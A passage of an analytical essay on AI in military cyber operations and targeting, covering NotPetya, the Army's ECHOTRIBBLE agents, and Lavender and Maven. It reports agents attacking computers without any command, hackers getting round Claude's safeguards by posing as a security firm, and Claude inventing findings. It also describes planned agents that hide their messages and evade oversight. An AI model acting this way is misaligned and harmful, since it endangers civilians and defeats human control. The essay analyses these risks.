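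The cyberattack on Synnovis, a laboratory company, forced hospitals to postpone 10,152 appointments and 1,710 procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. The attackers never touched the hospitals' own buildings or equipment. The hospitals also couldn't match blood to patients, so they gave everyone type O, which is safe for all, and this contributed to a national shortage. A planner who wanted only to disable the company would have had trouble predicting the effect on the country's blood supplies.

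### NotPetya

The most costly cyber attack on record shows how much further code can spread. On 27 June 2017, Russian hackers hid a destructive program in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used to file their taxes. The program, later called NotPetya, looked like ransomware but was a wiper, so victims could not recover their files even if they paid.

NotPetya spread by itself in two ways. It stole passwords from each infected computer and tried them on others, and it exploited a flaw in Windows using a tool that had leaked from the U.S. National Security Agency. Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw, but passwords stolen from one unpatched computer could give NotPetya access to hundreds of patched ones. It could therefore spread from any multinational company's office in Ukraine to the rest of the company's worldwide network.

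NotPetya reached dozens of countries within hours. It disabled the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. Maersk recovered a vital part of its network from a single intact copy in Ghana, which survived because a local power cut had taken the machine holding it offline. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million and had to borrow vaccine doses from the U.S. government's stockpile. Heritage Valley Health System's hospitals in Pennsylvania lost access to patient records. NotPetya even reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

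The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion, a figure that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg in 2018. The estimate is rough because many companies never published their losses. The U.S. indictment of the six GRU officers also covers NotPetya. Nobody has confirmed a death from the attack, but it disrupted several hospitals, so it may have caused some.

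It isn't clear how much of this Russia intended. The hackers chose a Ukrainian program as their starting point, which suggests that Ukraine was the target, but they included no checks like the ones Stuxnet used to look for one particular plant. They may not have cared who else suffered.

A cyberattack can therefore do more widespread and less predictable harm than a bomb. Bombs miss, and planners choose the wrong building, but armed forces have decades of test data on how far a blast reaches. Nobody had comparable data on how far NotPetya would spread, because that depended on the passwords and office networks of thousands of companies. It was aimed at Ukraine but also shut down a port terminal in New Jersey, which a missile fired at Kyiv could not do.

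NotPetya had many victims, but most of them lost only money and weeks of work. Bombing on the same scale would have killed a huge number of people. A cyber attack as severe as bombing and as widespread as NotPetya would have to break or endanger something physical at many sites at once. That is difficult because industrial sites differ so much, although many use the same controllers.

### The sceptics' case

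Some scholars think people greatly overrate cyber attacks. Thomas Rid made the best-known version of this argument in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article that he expanded into a book the next year. Rid read the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz as saying that an act of war must be potentially lethal, be a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and serve a political goal. He found no known cyber attack that met all three conditions. He classed the attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are all much older than computers.

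Rid also argued that code can make conflict less violent. Of his points, this one best supports confining AI to non-kinetic operations. A state that wants to stop a factory can disable its machines without killing the people inside. Stuxnet is a good example, since the main military alternative was an air strike on Natanz.

The record since 2012 mostly supports Rid. But his argument was about whether cyber attacks amount to war, and an attack can do great harm without being an act of war. NotPetya caused over $10 billion of damage, and he could still reasonably call it sabotage. The hospital studies are a bigger problem for the view that cyber attacks are non-violent, because they suggest that the attacks cause deaths that nobody intended.

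Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov tested a different claim, that cyber attacks influence the fighting. In *Invisible Digital Front*, first published in 2017, they compared the timing of more than 1,800 cyber attacks with that of more than 26,000 violent events in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. If cyber attacks helped one side to fight or forced the other to back off, violence should have changed after them, but it hardly did. Hackers on both sides also struggled to respond to events on the battlefield, and data from Syria gave similar results.

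This is good evidence that the cyber attacks of that period had little military value. It is weaker evidence about harm, because the study measured fighting and not what happened to civilians. Many of the attacks in its data were also simple floods of traffic to websites. The researchers concluded only that cyber attacks were not yet effective as tools of coercion.

Lennart Maschmeyer offered an explanation for such disappointing results in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). A bomber forces its way in, but a hacker has to turn someone else's system against its owner without being noticed. This creates a trade-off between three things that a commander wants:

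- Speed requires cutting short the months of study that reveal how the system works, so the effects are likely to be weaker or harder to predict.
- Intensity requires reaching more systems or more sensitive ones, which takes time and raises the chance of discovery or of an unplanned failure.
- Control requires detailed knowledge and careful testing, which slow everything down and often limit how much damage the operation can do.

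A cyber operation usually can't gain speed, strength or control without giving up some of the others. Maschmeyer tested this on Russian operations against Ukraine and found that they tended to be too slow, too weak or too unpredictable to achieve much. The 2015 and 2016 blackouts took a long time to prepare and lasted only hours. NotPetya had far stronger effects, but its makers lost control of it.

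The October 2022 attack fits this pattern fairly well. Proska and colleagues found that Sandworm had simplified its methods, probably to keep up with the pace of the war. It prepared the attack faster than the earlier blackouts but did less to the control systems.

Maschmeyer's argument explains why cyber operations disappoint the officers who order them, but it doesn't set a maximum on the harm these operations can do to civilians. The trade-off means that an attacker who wants fast, intense effects has to give up control. A careful military might decide that this makes the operation useless, but a reckless or desperate one might go ahead anyway, and the result could be another NotPetya.

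### Cyber operations that open the way for bombs

Armed forces increasingly use cyber operations together with bombing rather than as an alternative to it. About an hour before Russia's ground invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems belonging to customers of the company Viasat. The users included Ukraine's armed forces and a German wind turbine company, which lost its remote connection to about 5,800 turbines.

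On 3 January 2026, U.S. forces raided Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said most of the city's lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise" that the United States had. General Dan Caine, the top U.S. military officer, said Cyber Command and Space Command had helped "create a pathway" for the forces, according to RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* (2026).

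Nobody outside the U.S. government can be sure how much of the blackout was caused by a cyberattack. Former officials told Axios that it looked like a military cyber operation. U.S. officials briefed on the raid went further in Barnes and Kurmanaev's *Cyberattack in Venezuela demonstrated precision of U.S. capabilities* (2026), saying that the operation had also allowed the lights to be turned back on. If they are right, it would be a strong example of a reversible attack on a city's power. But *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (Brumfield, 2026) cites photographs, videos and local accounts of serious physical damage to at least three substations. Both accounts could be true if U.S. forces used cyberattacks against some parts of the grid and explosives against others.

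Trump said of Caracas that night, "it was dark, and it was deadly." The blackout helped armed troops reach their target, so any harm it caused added to the harm from the raid instead of replacing it.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in Iran. The United States and Israel began bombing the country on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Caine said that Cyber Command and Space Command were the "first movers", using non-kinetic effects to disrupt Iran's ability "to see, communicate, and respond".

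Caine's account comes from one side in the war, and outsiders can't easily check it. Williams (2026) also tries to piece together the digital side of the war in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, whose editor calls it one of the hardest parts of the conflict to observe. The bombing would presumably have gone ahead without help from hackers, perhaps with more American losses. It might even have killed more Iranians, because a force that can't disable a radar station by hacking may have to bomb it.

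But the Iranian case is a serious problem for the proposed limit. An AI could have done all of Cyber Command's work that morning while staying non-kinetic. If that work made the strikes possible or more effective, the AI would be partly responsible for some of the deaths, even though its operation would count as harmless to human life under the limit. The AI's contribution is hard to measure, but ignoring it would understate the harm.

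### Can hacking start a shooting war?

A cyber operation can also lead to bombing if the victim answers with force. The best-known example is from 5 May 2019, when Israel's armed forces said they had stopped a cyber attack by Hamas and then bombed the building in Gaza where its hackers worked. Many commentators described this as the first time a military had answered hacking with an immediate air strike.

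Israel's bombing of the hackers' office is weak evidence that hacking causes escalation. Israel and armed groups in Gaza were already exchanging heavy fire at the time, and Israel was bombing many other buildings. The cyber attack had already failed, so the office may have been just one more target.

The opposite case is better documented. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off. He said a general had told him to expect about 150 deaths. Cyber Command reportedly attacked computers that Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers instead. The non-kinetic operation gave the president a way to respond with no known deaths, which is the best outcome supporters of the limit could hope for.

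Jacquelyn Schneider reviewed crisis games that the U.S. Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016 and found that players were reluctant to answer cyber attacks with military force, even when the attacks hit important infrastructure. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), by Schneider and Sarah Kreps, describes a survey experiment in which Americans read about attacks that had similar effects but used different means. They were less willing to retaliate with force against cyber attacks. This suggests that people see cyber attacks as different in kind from bombing, and that this makes escalation less likely.

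The games have limits. Players know that no one will die, and a real president whose citizens were freezing without power would face much more pressure to retaliate. Language models in simulated crises can also behave quite differently from people. There is little experience of cyber attacks that kill large numbers of people, so nobody knows whether leaders would show the same restraint after one.

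Attackers also risk less if governments rarely answer hacking with force, so they may hack more often, as Iran may have done against American water systems. Soon after the first strikes on Iran, CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* predicted that Iran would respond largely through cyberspace because it could not match its enemies' conventional forces. Many small attacks could together do more harm than a few large ones, and each would bring another chance of a mistake.

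The most worrying results come from games about nuclear weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players. Some teams learned that the enemy might be able to hack their nuclear control systems, and some learned that they could hack the enemy's. Fear of being hacked gave teams no immediate reason to launch nuclear weapons first. But teams that could hack the enemy tended to become overconfident and plan more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. Teams that felt vulnerable were sometimes drawn to automating their weapons or letting lower commanders launch without waiting for orders.

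## Does harm grow when AI runs the cyber operation?

Most cyber operations in the public record needed skilled people and a lot of time. The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine spent months inside the power companies' networks first. Few teams can do this, which has helped to keep serious operations rare. If AI can do much of the work, a rule that confines AI to non-kinetic operations could permit far more harm than past operations suggest.

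Autonomous cyber capabilities, which run without real-time human control, are older than today's AI agents. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024), a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, treats autonomy as control that people exercise in advance, not as a lack of control. Autonomy comes in degrees and doesn't require AI. A firewall that blocks suspicious traffic by fixed rules has some autonomy, and Stuxnet had some too.

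Unlike Stuxnet, an AI agent is given a goal and chooses the steps itself. Suppose a planner tells an agent to shut down the fuel pumps at an enemy airfield. The agent might discover that the company maintaining the pumps also works for a hospital, and go through the hospital's computers because their passwords are weak. If it crashes one of those computers, patients could suffer even though no human chose to involve a hospital.

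### What changes without a human at the controls

The simplest change is in the number of operations. A team of hackers can manage only a few difficult operations at once, but an armed force can run as many copies of an agent as its computers allow. Suppose each operation has a 1% chance of seriously harming someone outside the target. The chance of at least one such accident is about 5% across five operations and about 63% across 100, even though each operation is no more dangerous than before.

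That calculation assumes the accidents are independent, which they probably wouldn't be. Copies of one agent share blind spots, so if one copy misreads a type of pump controller, the others are likely to misread it too. There might then be fewer separate accidents, but some could affect dozens of places at once.

Agents also leave people less time to step in. Haataja is particularly worried about automatic "hack-backs", in which software that detects an intrusion attacks the computer it seems to come from. Two countries' systems could attack each other before any official knew. The software would also have to identify the culprit within seconds, whereas U.S. officials still called their findings preliminary well after the July 2026 attacks on Minnesota's water systems.

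An AI's behaviour is also harder to predict than a fixed program's. Engineers can read a fixed program line by line and work out what it will do in a given situation, but they can't do this reliably with a large neural network, whose outputs sometimes surprise its designers. Testing helps, but testers can only try the situations they think of, and an enemy's computer network will contain others.

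Finally, unlike a faulty drone, a faulty agent can copy itself, and it may be running on hundreds of machines by the time anyone notices. Armed forces and civilians share many networks, so some of those machines could belong to hospitals or water companies. NotPetya spread around the world using only two methods, and an agent that could look for new ones as it spread might be harder to contain.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

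The U.S. Army wants agents of roughly this kind for a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. The programme attracted wide attention on 19 October 2026, when *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) described documents that Army Cyber Command had sent to possible contractors. The Army asked for agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". It told contractors who asked that the programme was "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting something from it.

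Some of the plan was already public. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found slides from a June event for contractors in Augusta, Georgia. In one example, the tool starts from one laptop, searches the network for more machines, and builds a tailored version of itself for each: a Windows 11 PC, an Apple desktop and an iPad. According to a web page for the programme, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" in "contested, air-gapped, or cloud-native systems".

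The last two settings are difficult for opposite reasons. An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks, so operators may be unable to reach an agent inside it. A cloud system is easier to reach, but it runs in data centres where many customers share the same machines, and most of those customers are usually civilians.

Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) summarises more of what The Intercept found. The Army could give the agents "predefined triggers" that determine what they attack and where, but it also wants them to be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior". They would report back as little as possible, hide the messages they had to send, and delete themselves when finished. Deletion leaves less code for an enemy to reuse and fewer copies that could cause trouble later, but it also removes evidence. If a civilian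 system failed on the night of an operation, even the Army might have trouble finding out whether its agents were responsible.

The programme is at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 proposals, five presented their ideas, and the Army picked one on 8 October without naming the winner. The prototype was due around 23 November, according to the slides, about six months after work was due to start. It will probably be late, because the contract had not yet been awarded in October. If the prototype takes six months, it will arrive in April 2027 at the earliest.

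Several important details are not public. "Target" could mean an air defence computer or a civilian power company. It is unclear whether an operator could recall an agent, how many copies of itself the agent could make, or what it should do if it reached a hospital's network. Army Cyber Command did not respond to The Intercept's questions, which included how it would prevent inadvertent damage. The Army may have good answers and prefer to keep them secret, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't require it to have any, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities.

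### The critics and the Army

Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company and used to work in cybersecurity for the U.S. government, accepted that an agent might well hit its target but asked how it would get there. Enemy hackers sometimes hide by working through other people's computers. If they were using an American water utility's computers, he asked, would the agent disable the utility too? Many small utilities have no cybersecurity staff to notice an agent or repair what it broke.

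Anderson's question is good because it doesn't assume the agent is malicious or even badly made. An agent that did exactly what the Army asked could still cause this accident if "neutralize" applied to every computer the enemy was using.

William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the U.S. military, argued that current AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous". Krueger also leads an organisation that wants a moratorium on AI development, but he based his warning on real incidents in which AI systems attacked computers that weren't their intended targets.

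Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, had described the command's general approach to agents a week before the story appeared. In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, Ceder (2026) reports him saying that all of the agents' work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" at present. Staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and a board then decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank also said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

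This is a sensible way to introduce a new technology, and the clean record is encouraging. But that record comes from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and from the Army's own network, where staff know the equipment and can shut things down. Staff would have neither advantage on an enemy's network. The human supervision may also be temporary, since Eubank described a plan to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

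Some researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point are less confident. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that AI agents are changing cyber operations faster than anyone is developing the means to use them responsibly. They call the result a "control deficit".

### What other armed forces are building

Most comparable programmes that governments have disclosed are defensive. QinetiQ's *autonomous resilient cyber defence event* describes British work on agents that would let military platforms detect and resist cyber attacks with less human help. The U.S. defence research agency DARPA works with Britain and Canada on CASTLE, a programme that trains AI to defend networks against skilled, persistent intruders, according to I-Connect007's *DARPA Collaborates with UK and Canadian Government Partners*.

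A NATO research group gave a good reason for such projects in 2019. It imagined a drone under cyber attack while enemy jamming has cut its radio link. No human can help, so the drone needs an onboard agent to find and destroy the hostile code.

Australia has gone further in public. Haataja notes that the country's electronic intelligence agency promises "AI-supported offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" through its REDSPICE project. That wording could cover anything from software that sorts data for human hackers to a fully autonomous agent. Governments usually keep offensive cyber tools secret, so the public list probably understates how many governments are building them.

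International rules have not kept up with the use of AI in cyber operations. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in one set of UN meetings and cyber operations in another, and Haataja found that the cyber talks largely ignored autonomy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees a similar gap in the European Union, whose cybersecurity and AI rules are written for human operators and software that doesn't change.

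### How capable are the agents?

The first good evidence from a real operation came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made only a handful of important decisions in each intrusion. The hackers got round Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

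Claude also sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret it had uncovered, so the hackers had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail to verify its account. The campaign was espionage, and copying files is much easier than making a turbine fail, but it is still strong evidence that AI can handle most of the steps of a break-in. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the AI security company Irregular, concluded that agents were good enough for states to use in live operations but still visibly unreliable. It suggested that attackers could adapt the same methods to sabotage industrial equipment.

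In October 2026, the cybersecurity company Frenos published tests of that next step. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out how to achieve a particular effect. In 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan, three of the models succeeded about 90% of the time.

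The other results were much lower and rather puzzling. Three models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9–31.9% of attempts. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% and the best American one in 5.2%. Some of the low scores might reflect safeguards that made models refuse, not a lack of skill. Outsiders can't easily tell, because Frenos did not name the models.

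Frenos sells security to industrial companies, so it benefits from their fear. But it used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thought better tools would have raised the scores. The 36.2% matters most for the spread of the ability, because a company can cut off a customer who misuses its model, as Anthropic did with the spies, but it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

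Agents have also attacked computers without any command to do so. Bot Mutiny summarises The Intercept's list of recent cases of this, which includes break-ins at the Australian government and the AI company Hugging Face, an upload of malicious software to the code-sharing platform RubyGems, and an attempt to hack the U.S. Education Department. These cases show that commercial developers with strong reasons to prevent such behaviour have not reliably prevented it, though they don't show how often a military agent would attack without a command.

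### What the law expects of those who use them

The law of war treats an AI agent as a tool, so the people and governments that use it remain responsible for what it does. Several rules require them to make a serious effort to prevent harm, even though they can't guarantee the result. Lawyers call this a duty of care, or due diligence.

Even in peacetime, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers must understand how the weapon will behave in normal use, though they don't have to foresee every misuse. An agent that learns is hard to review because its behavior may change after approval, so a significant update could call for a new review. Few states have published a legal review of any cyber tool.

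The rule covers only weapons, and on one common view, software is a weapon only if it is designed or used for an "attack". Under the restrictive reading of that word, an agent that could only disable computers might not need a review. Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 36 binds states that haven't ratified the protocol, such as the United States.

Once an operation counts as an attack, those who plan it must take all feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military needs into account. For an autonomous agent, planners could build many of these precautions into the software:

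| Precaution | What it could mean for an agent | What is known about ECHOTRIBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Strike only targets that a commander has approved | Preset triggers, but also "Self-Directed Behavior" |
| Keep side effects small | Limit the number of copies and set an expiry date | Agents copy themselves, then delete themselves when finished |
| Suspend the attack if it looks unlawful | Stop when in doubt, and let an operator take over | Little contact with operators; no public details of a way to stop it |

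Planners also need to know where the agent is going. They may have to map both the target and the civilian networks around it, and collect information from outside cyberspace. An agent could do some of the mapping, but people would still have to check its conclusions.

Whether the law requires a human to watch the operation in real time depends on the target and the agent. It might be lawful to let an agent act unsupervised against one approved military target that is easy to recognise from technical data, has no links to civilian systems, and sits on a network that rarely changes. The agent would also have to be predictable and stop if in doubt. Stuxnet arguably came close to meeting these conditions. Few targets meet them, because so much equipment serves both soldiers and civilians. In most other cases, having a person who can monitor the agent and call off the attack is probably a feasible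 precaution, and therefore legally required.

The Army's request for "minimal human oversight" in contested and cloud systems seems hard to reconcile with this. Contested networks change constantly, and many civilians use cloud systems. The request isn't unlawful in itself, since commanders could restrict the agents to suitable targets or supervise them more closely than the specification requires. But the Army would then be buying a tool mainly for its ability to run with little oversight, which it could lawfully use only in a narrow range of cases.

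Human control also has to be effective. If an agent makes hundreds of decisions a second, an officer watching a summary scroll past can't assess any of them. A pause before each irreversible step would be more useful, although it would reduce some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

When an operation falls short of an attack, the main obligation is the vaguer duty of constant care for civilians. Suppose an AI agent corrupts the data that an enemy uses to train its targeting software. The operation breaks nothing, but if the software then misclassifies buses as troop carriers, civilians may die. Commanders have to consider even consequences that are several steps removed from the operation.

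### Could AI make cyber operations safer?

Supporters of autonomy can reply that AI might reduce mistakes. In 2021, the U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence predicted that AI would make cyber attacks "more precise and tailored". IBM researchers had demonstrated one way to do this in 2018 with DeepLocker, an experimental program that stayed locked until it recognised a particular person's face through a computer's camera. A military could use the same method to restrict code to an enemy commander's computer.

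An agent could also be more careful than a tired or hurried human planner. It could examine every connection on a power company's network and notice that a substation supplies a hospital. I expect this to help in some operations.

Even if AI makes each operation more precise, total harm can grow if armed forces run more operations. The same commission predicted that AI would speed up cyber warfare and make campaigns effective on a larger scale. If agents halved the risk of an accident in each operation but armed forces ran ten times as many operations, there would be five times as many accidents.

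Haataja is fairly optimistic about offensive operations. He argues that planners generally know the expected effects in advance and can design the software to stay within the law, whereas automatic hack-backs require complicated judgements on the spot. His argument is convincing for a program like Stuxnet, whose makers knew the plant it targeted, but less so for an agent that navigates an unfamiliar network on its own, because its planners may not know which computers it will reach.

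The case for using AI in cyber defence is stronger. Attackers already use AI, and defenders who wait for human approval may respond too late. The Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that read data from its network sensors and automatically act against intruders, according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). As long as these agents stay on the Army's own network, most of their mistakes will affect the Army itself. They also create a new risk, as an Army official acknowledged: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed." But the benefits of defensive agents are not an argument for ECHOTRIBBLE, since an army can use such agents without it.

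Sceptics can also point out that nobody carried out the plans Frenos's models produced, and that Frenos gave the models information about the targets that real attackers have to steal. An attacker would still have to get in, stay hidden and defeat the plant's safeguards. Human experts failed at that last step in Kyiv and Saudi Arabia.

This is a strong objection to reading the 90% as a 90% chance of a blackout, but it is less reassuring about small utilities. The people who shut down the controls in Braham, Minnesota, apparently needed no elaborate plan, because the equipment was exposed to the internet. Failed attempts can also do harm. Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic or commands, so an agent that is only exploring a network might interrupt service by accident.

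### Does AI loosen the old trade-off?

Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that hackers must trade speed, intensity and control against one another depends largely on how long people take to study a target. AI may shorten that work considerably. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. He was describing analysis, not a complete operation, and he has an interest in promoting his command's agents. Even so, if studying a target takes weeks instead of months, a commander gains speed without accepting a weaker effect.

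Intensity should also become easier to achieve. Reaching many sites used to require either a large team or a program like NotPetya that spread blindly. Agents could study many sites and adapt to each one, so the differences between industrial plants would offer less protection against an attack that is both severe and widespread.

Control is harder to improve than speed or power. Better knowledge of a network and more thorough testing in simulations would help, but an agent can't produce a copy of a foreign power station to practise on. AI also adds a new source of error, because operators have to predict the agent's behaviour as well as the target's. For now, AI probably makes cyber operations faster and more powerful without making them equally controllable.

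A careful commander could use the time AI saves for more checks, which would reduce harm. In a war, commanders will be under pressure to use it for more operations. The trade-off used to discourage some operations, because slow ones with weak effects were often not worth the trouble. Once agents make them quick and easy, commanders have less reason to turn them down. Some facts that determine whether civilians get hurt, such as whether a hospital's generator will start, may not be on any network the agents can search.

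## Can an AI that only advises do as much harm as one that fires?

Maven, one of the U.S. military's most important AI systems, brings intelligence together on a digital map and helps officers choose targets, but doesn't hack or shoot anything itself. Every American regional command uses it, and in March 2026 the Pentagon moved to give it stable funding, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses information and recommends options to a human who decides. The broad version of the proposed limit would allow it, because analysis and advice are non-kinetic.

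Bad advice can do as much harm as a faulty autonomous weapon unless someone catches the mistake in time, because a missile kills the same people whether software or an officer releases it. Officials rely heavily on this human check. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", CNN reported. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the "critical distinction" is between AI that supports the kill chain (the steps that lead to a strike) and AI that controls it.

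### From data to strike

Suppose an army uses software to look for rocket crews in phone records, drone video, satellite images and old intelligence files. The software compares each person or building with examples that analysts labelled military, and gives each a score. Those that score above a cut-off go onto a list of nominations. A person reviews each nomination, a planner estimates the civilian harm and picks a munition, a commander approves the strike, and a crew releases the weapon.

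Errors can enter at every step, and a reviewer can catch only some of them:

| Step | How an error can enter | When a person could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | A file is years out of date, or a phone has changed hands | If the reviewer checks fresh images or another source |
| Scoring | A paramedic's movements resemble a fighter's | If the reviewer can see what produced the score |
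| Nominating | The cut-off is too low, so weak matches join the list | If the list shows how weak each match is |
| Reviewing | The reviewer reads only the software's summary | If the mistake is visible in the summary |
| Striking | Civilians arrive after the review | If someone is still watching the site |

Out-of-date data is especially hard to catch. A reviewer who checks the software's files may find a scoring mistake, but outdated files will still look consistent. Only evidence from another source would help, and finding it takes time.

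Officers often describe the arrangement as having a "human in the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites one definition of the term, which covers robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". An officer meets this definition whether they study a file for an hour or glance at a name and click "approve".

### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed allegations about hasty approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) summarises the main claims. Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 on how closely they matched known militants, and its list held as many as 37,000 people at one point. The officers said that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate, and that they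 spent seconds on each name. One of them, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), called the human reviewer a "rubber stamp" who took about "20 seconds", mainly to check that the target was male.

+972 has described two related systems. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings as targets. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. A system called Where's Daddy? reportedly alerts the military when someone on Lavender's list goes home, often to his family. Abraham's sources also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant early in the war.

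The Israeli military (IDF) rejects much of this. In a statement to The Guardian, it said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assesses the expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

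The IDF and the officers flatly disagree about what Lavender is. Their accounts of the reviews conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. Hurried staff can skip a required check. But the officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully test the allegations unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders, but that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy.

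The basic facts about Gospel are better established, because the IDF described it in November 2023 as a tool that uses AI to produce targets quickly and recommend them to an analyst. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a new system produced 100 a day. Israel's use of AI to recommend targets quickly is therefore established, but the error rate, the length of Lavender's list and the 20-second reviews remain allegations.

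### How many mistakes get through?

If the allegations are true, simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the reviewers:

wrongful approvals = nominations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

With 37,000 nominations and a 10% error rate, the list contains 3,700 people who should not be on it. The number of wrongful approvals then ranges widely:

| Share of errors that reviewers miss | Wrongful approvals |
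|---|---|
| 10% | 370 |
| 50% | 1,850 |
| 90% | 3,330 |

The number of deaths could be lower than the number of wrongful approvals, because the calculation assumes that every name came up for review, and the army would not have found and bombed everyone it approved. It could also be higher, because a strike on a family home can kill others besides the person on the list. If 370 wrongful approvals all led to strikes, and each strike also killed two relatives, 1,110 people would die even though the reviewers had caught nine errors out of ten.

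A reviewer who checks only whether the target is male can catch only the errors that involve women. If women made up a fifth of the wrong entries, the check would miss the other 80%, or 2,960 people. Reviewing 37,000 names this way, at 20 seconds each, would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work. Spending ten minutes on each name would take more than 6,000 hours, or about three years.

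"90% accurate" most likely means that about one name in ten on Lavender's list was wrong. It could instead mean that Lavender judged 90% of all Gazans correctly, but that doesn't fit a list of 37,000 names. Gaza had about 2.3 million people. If 30,000 of them were militants, wrongly marking 10% of the rest would put about 227,000 civilians on the list.

The formula also applies to autonomous weapons. They have no reviewer, so the share of errors missed is 100%, and the same list would lead to 3,700 wrongful attacks. Advice can therefore be much safer than autonomous fire if people review it carefully, but it is almost as harmful if they don't.

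However, one advisory system can supply targets to every aircraft and missile battery an army has. An autonomous weapon with 200 missiles and a 10% error rate would make 20 wrongful attacks before it ran out, far fewer than the 370 mistakes that even the careful reviewers of Lavender's list would miss.

Demand for targets can also raise the error rate. Abraham's sources said the length of Lavender's list depended on the threshold the army set for counting someone as a militant. An army that runs short of targets can lower that threshold, which adds weaker matches to the list.

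### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage. Palantir has since turned it into a system that combines many kinds of data and recommends combat actions. Anthropic's Claude was added to Maven in late 2024, and commanders can now generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The journalist Katrina Manson says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds. She says it could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and can handle 5,000 a day with them.

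If the error rate stayed the same and reviewers missed the same share of errors, five times as many files would lead to five times as many wrongful approvals. To keep that number from rising, reviewers would have to cut the share they miss to a fifth of its current level, despite the heavier workload.

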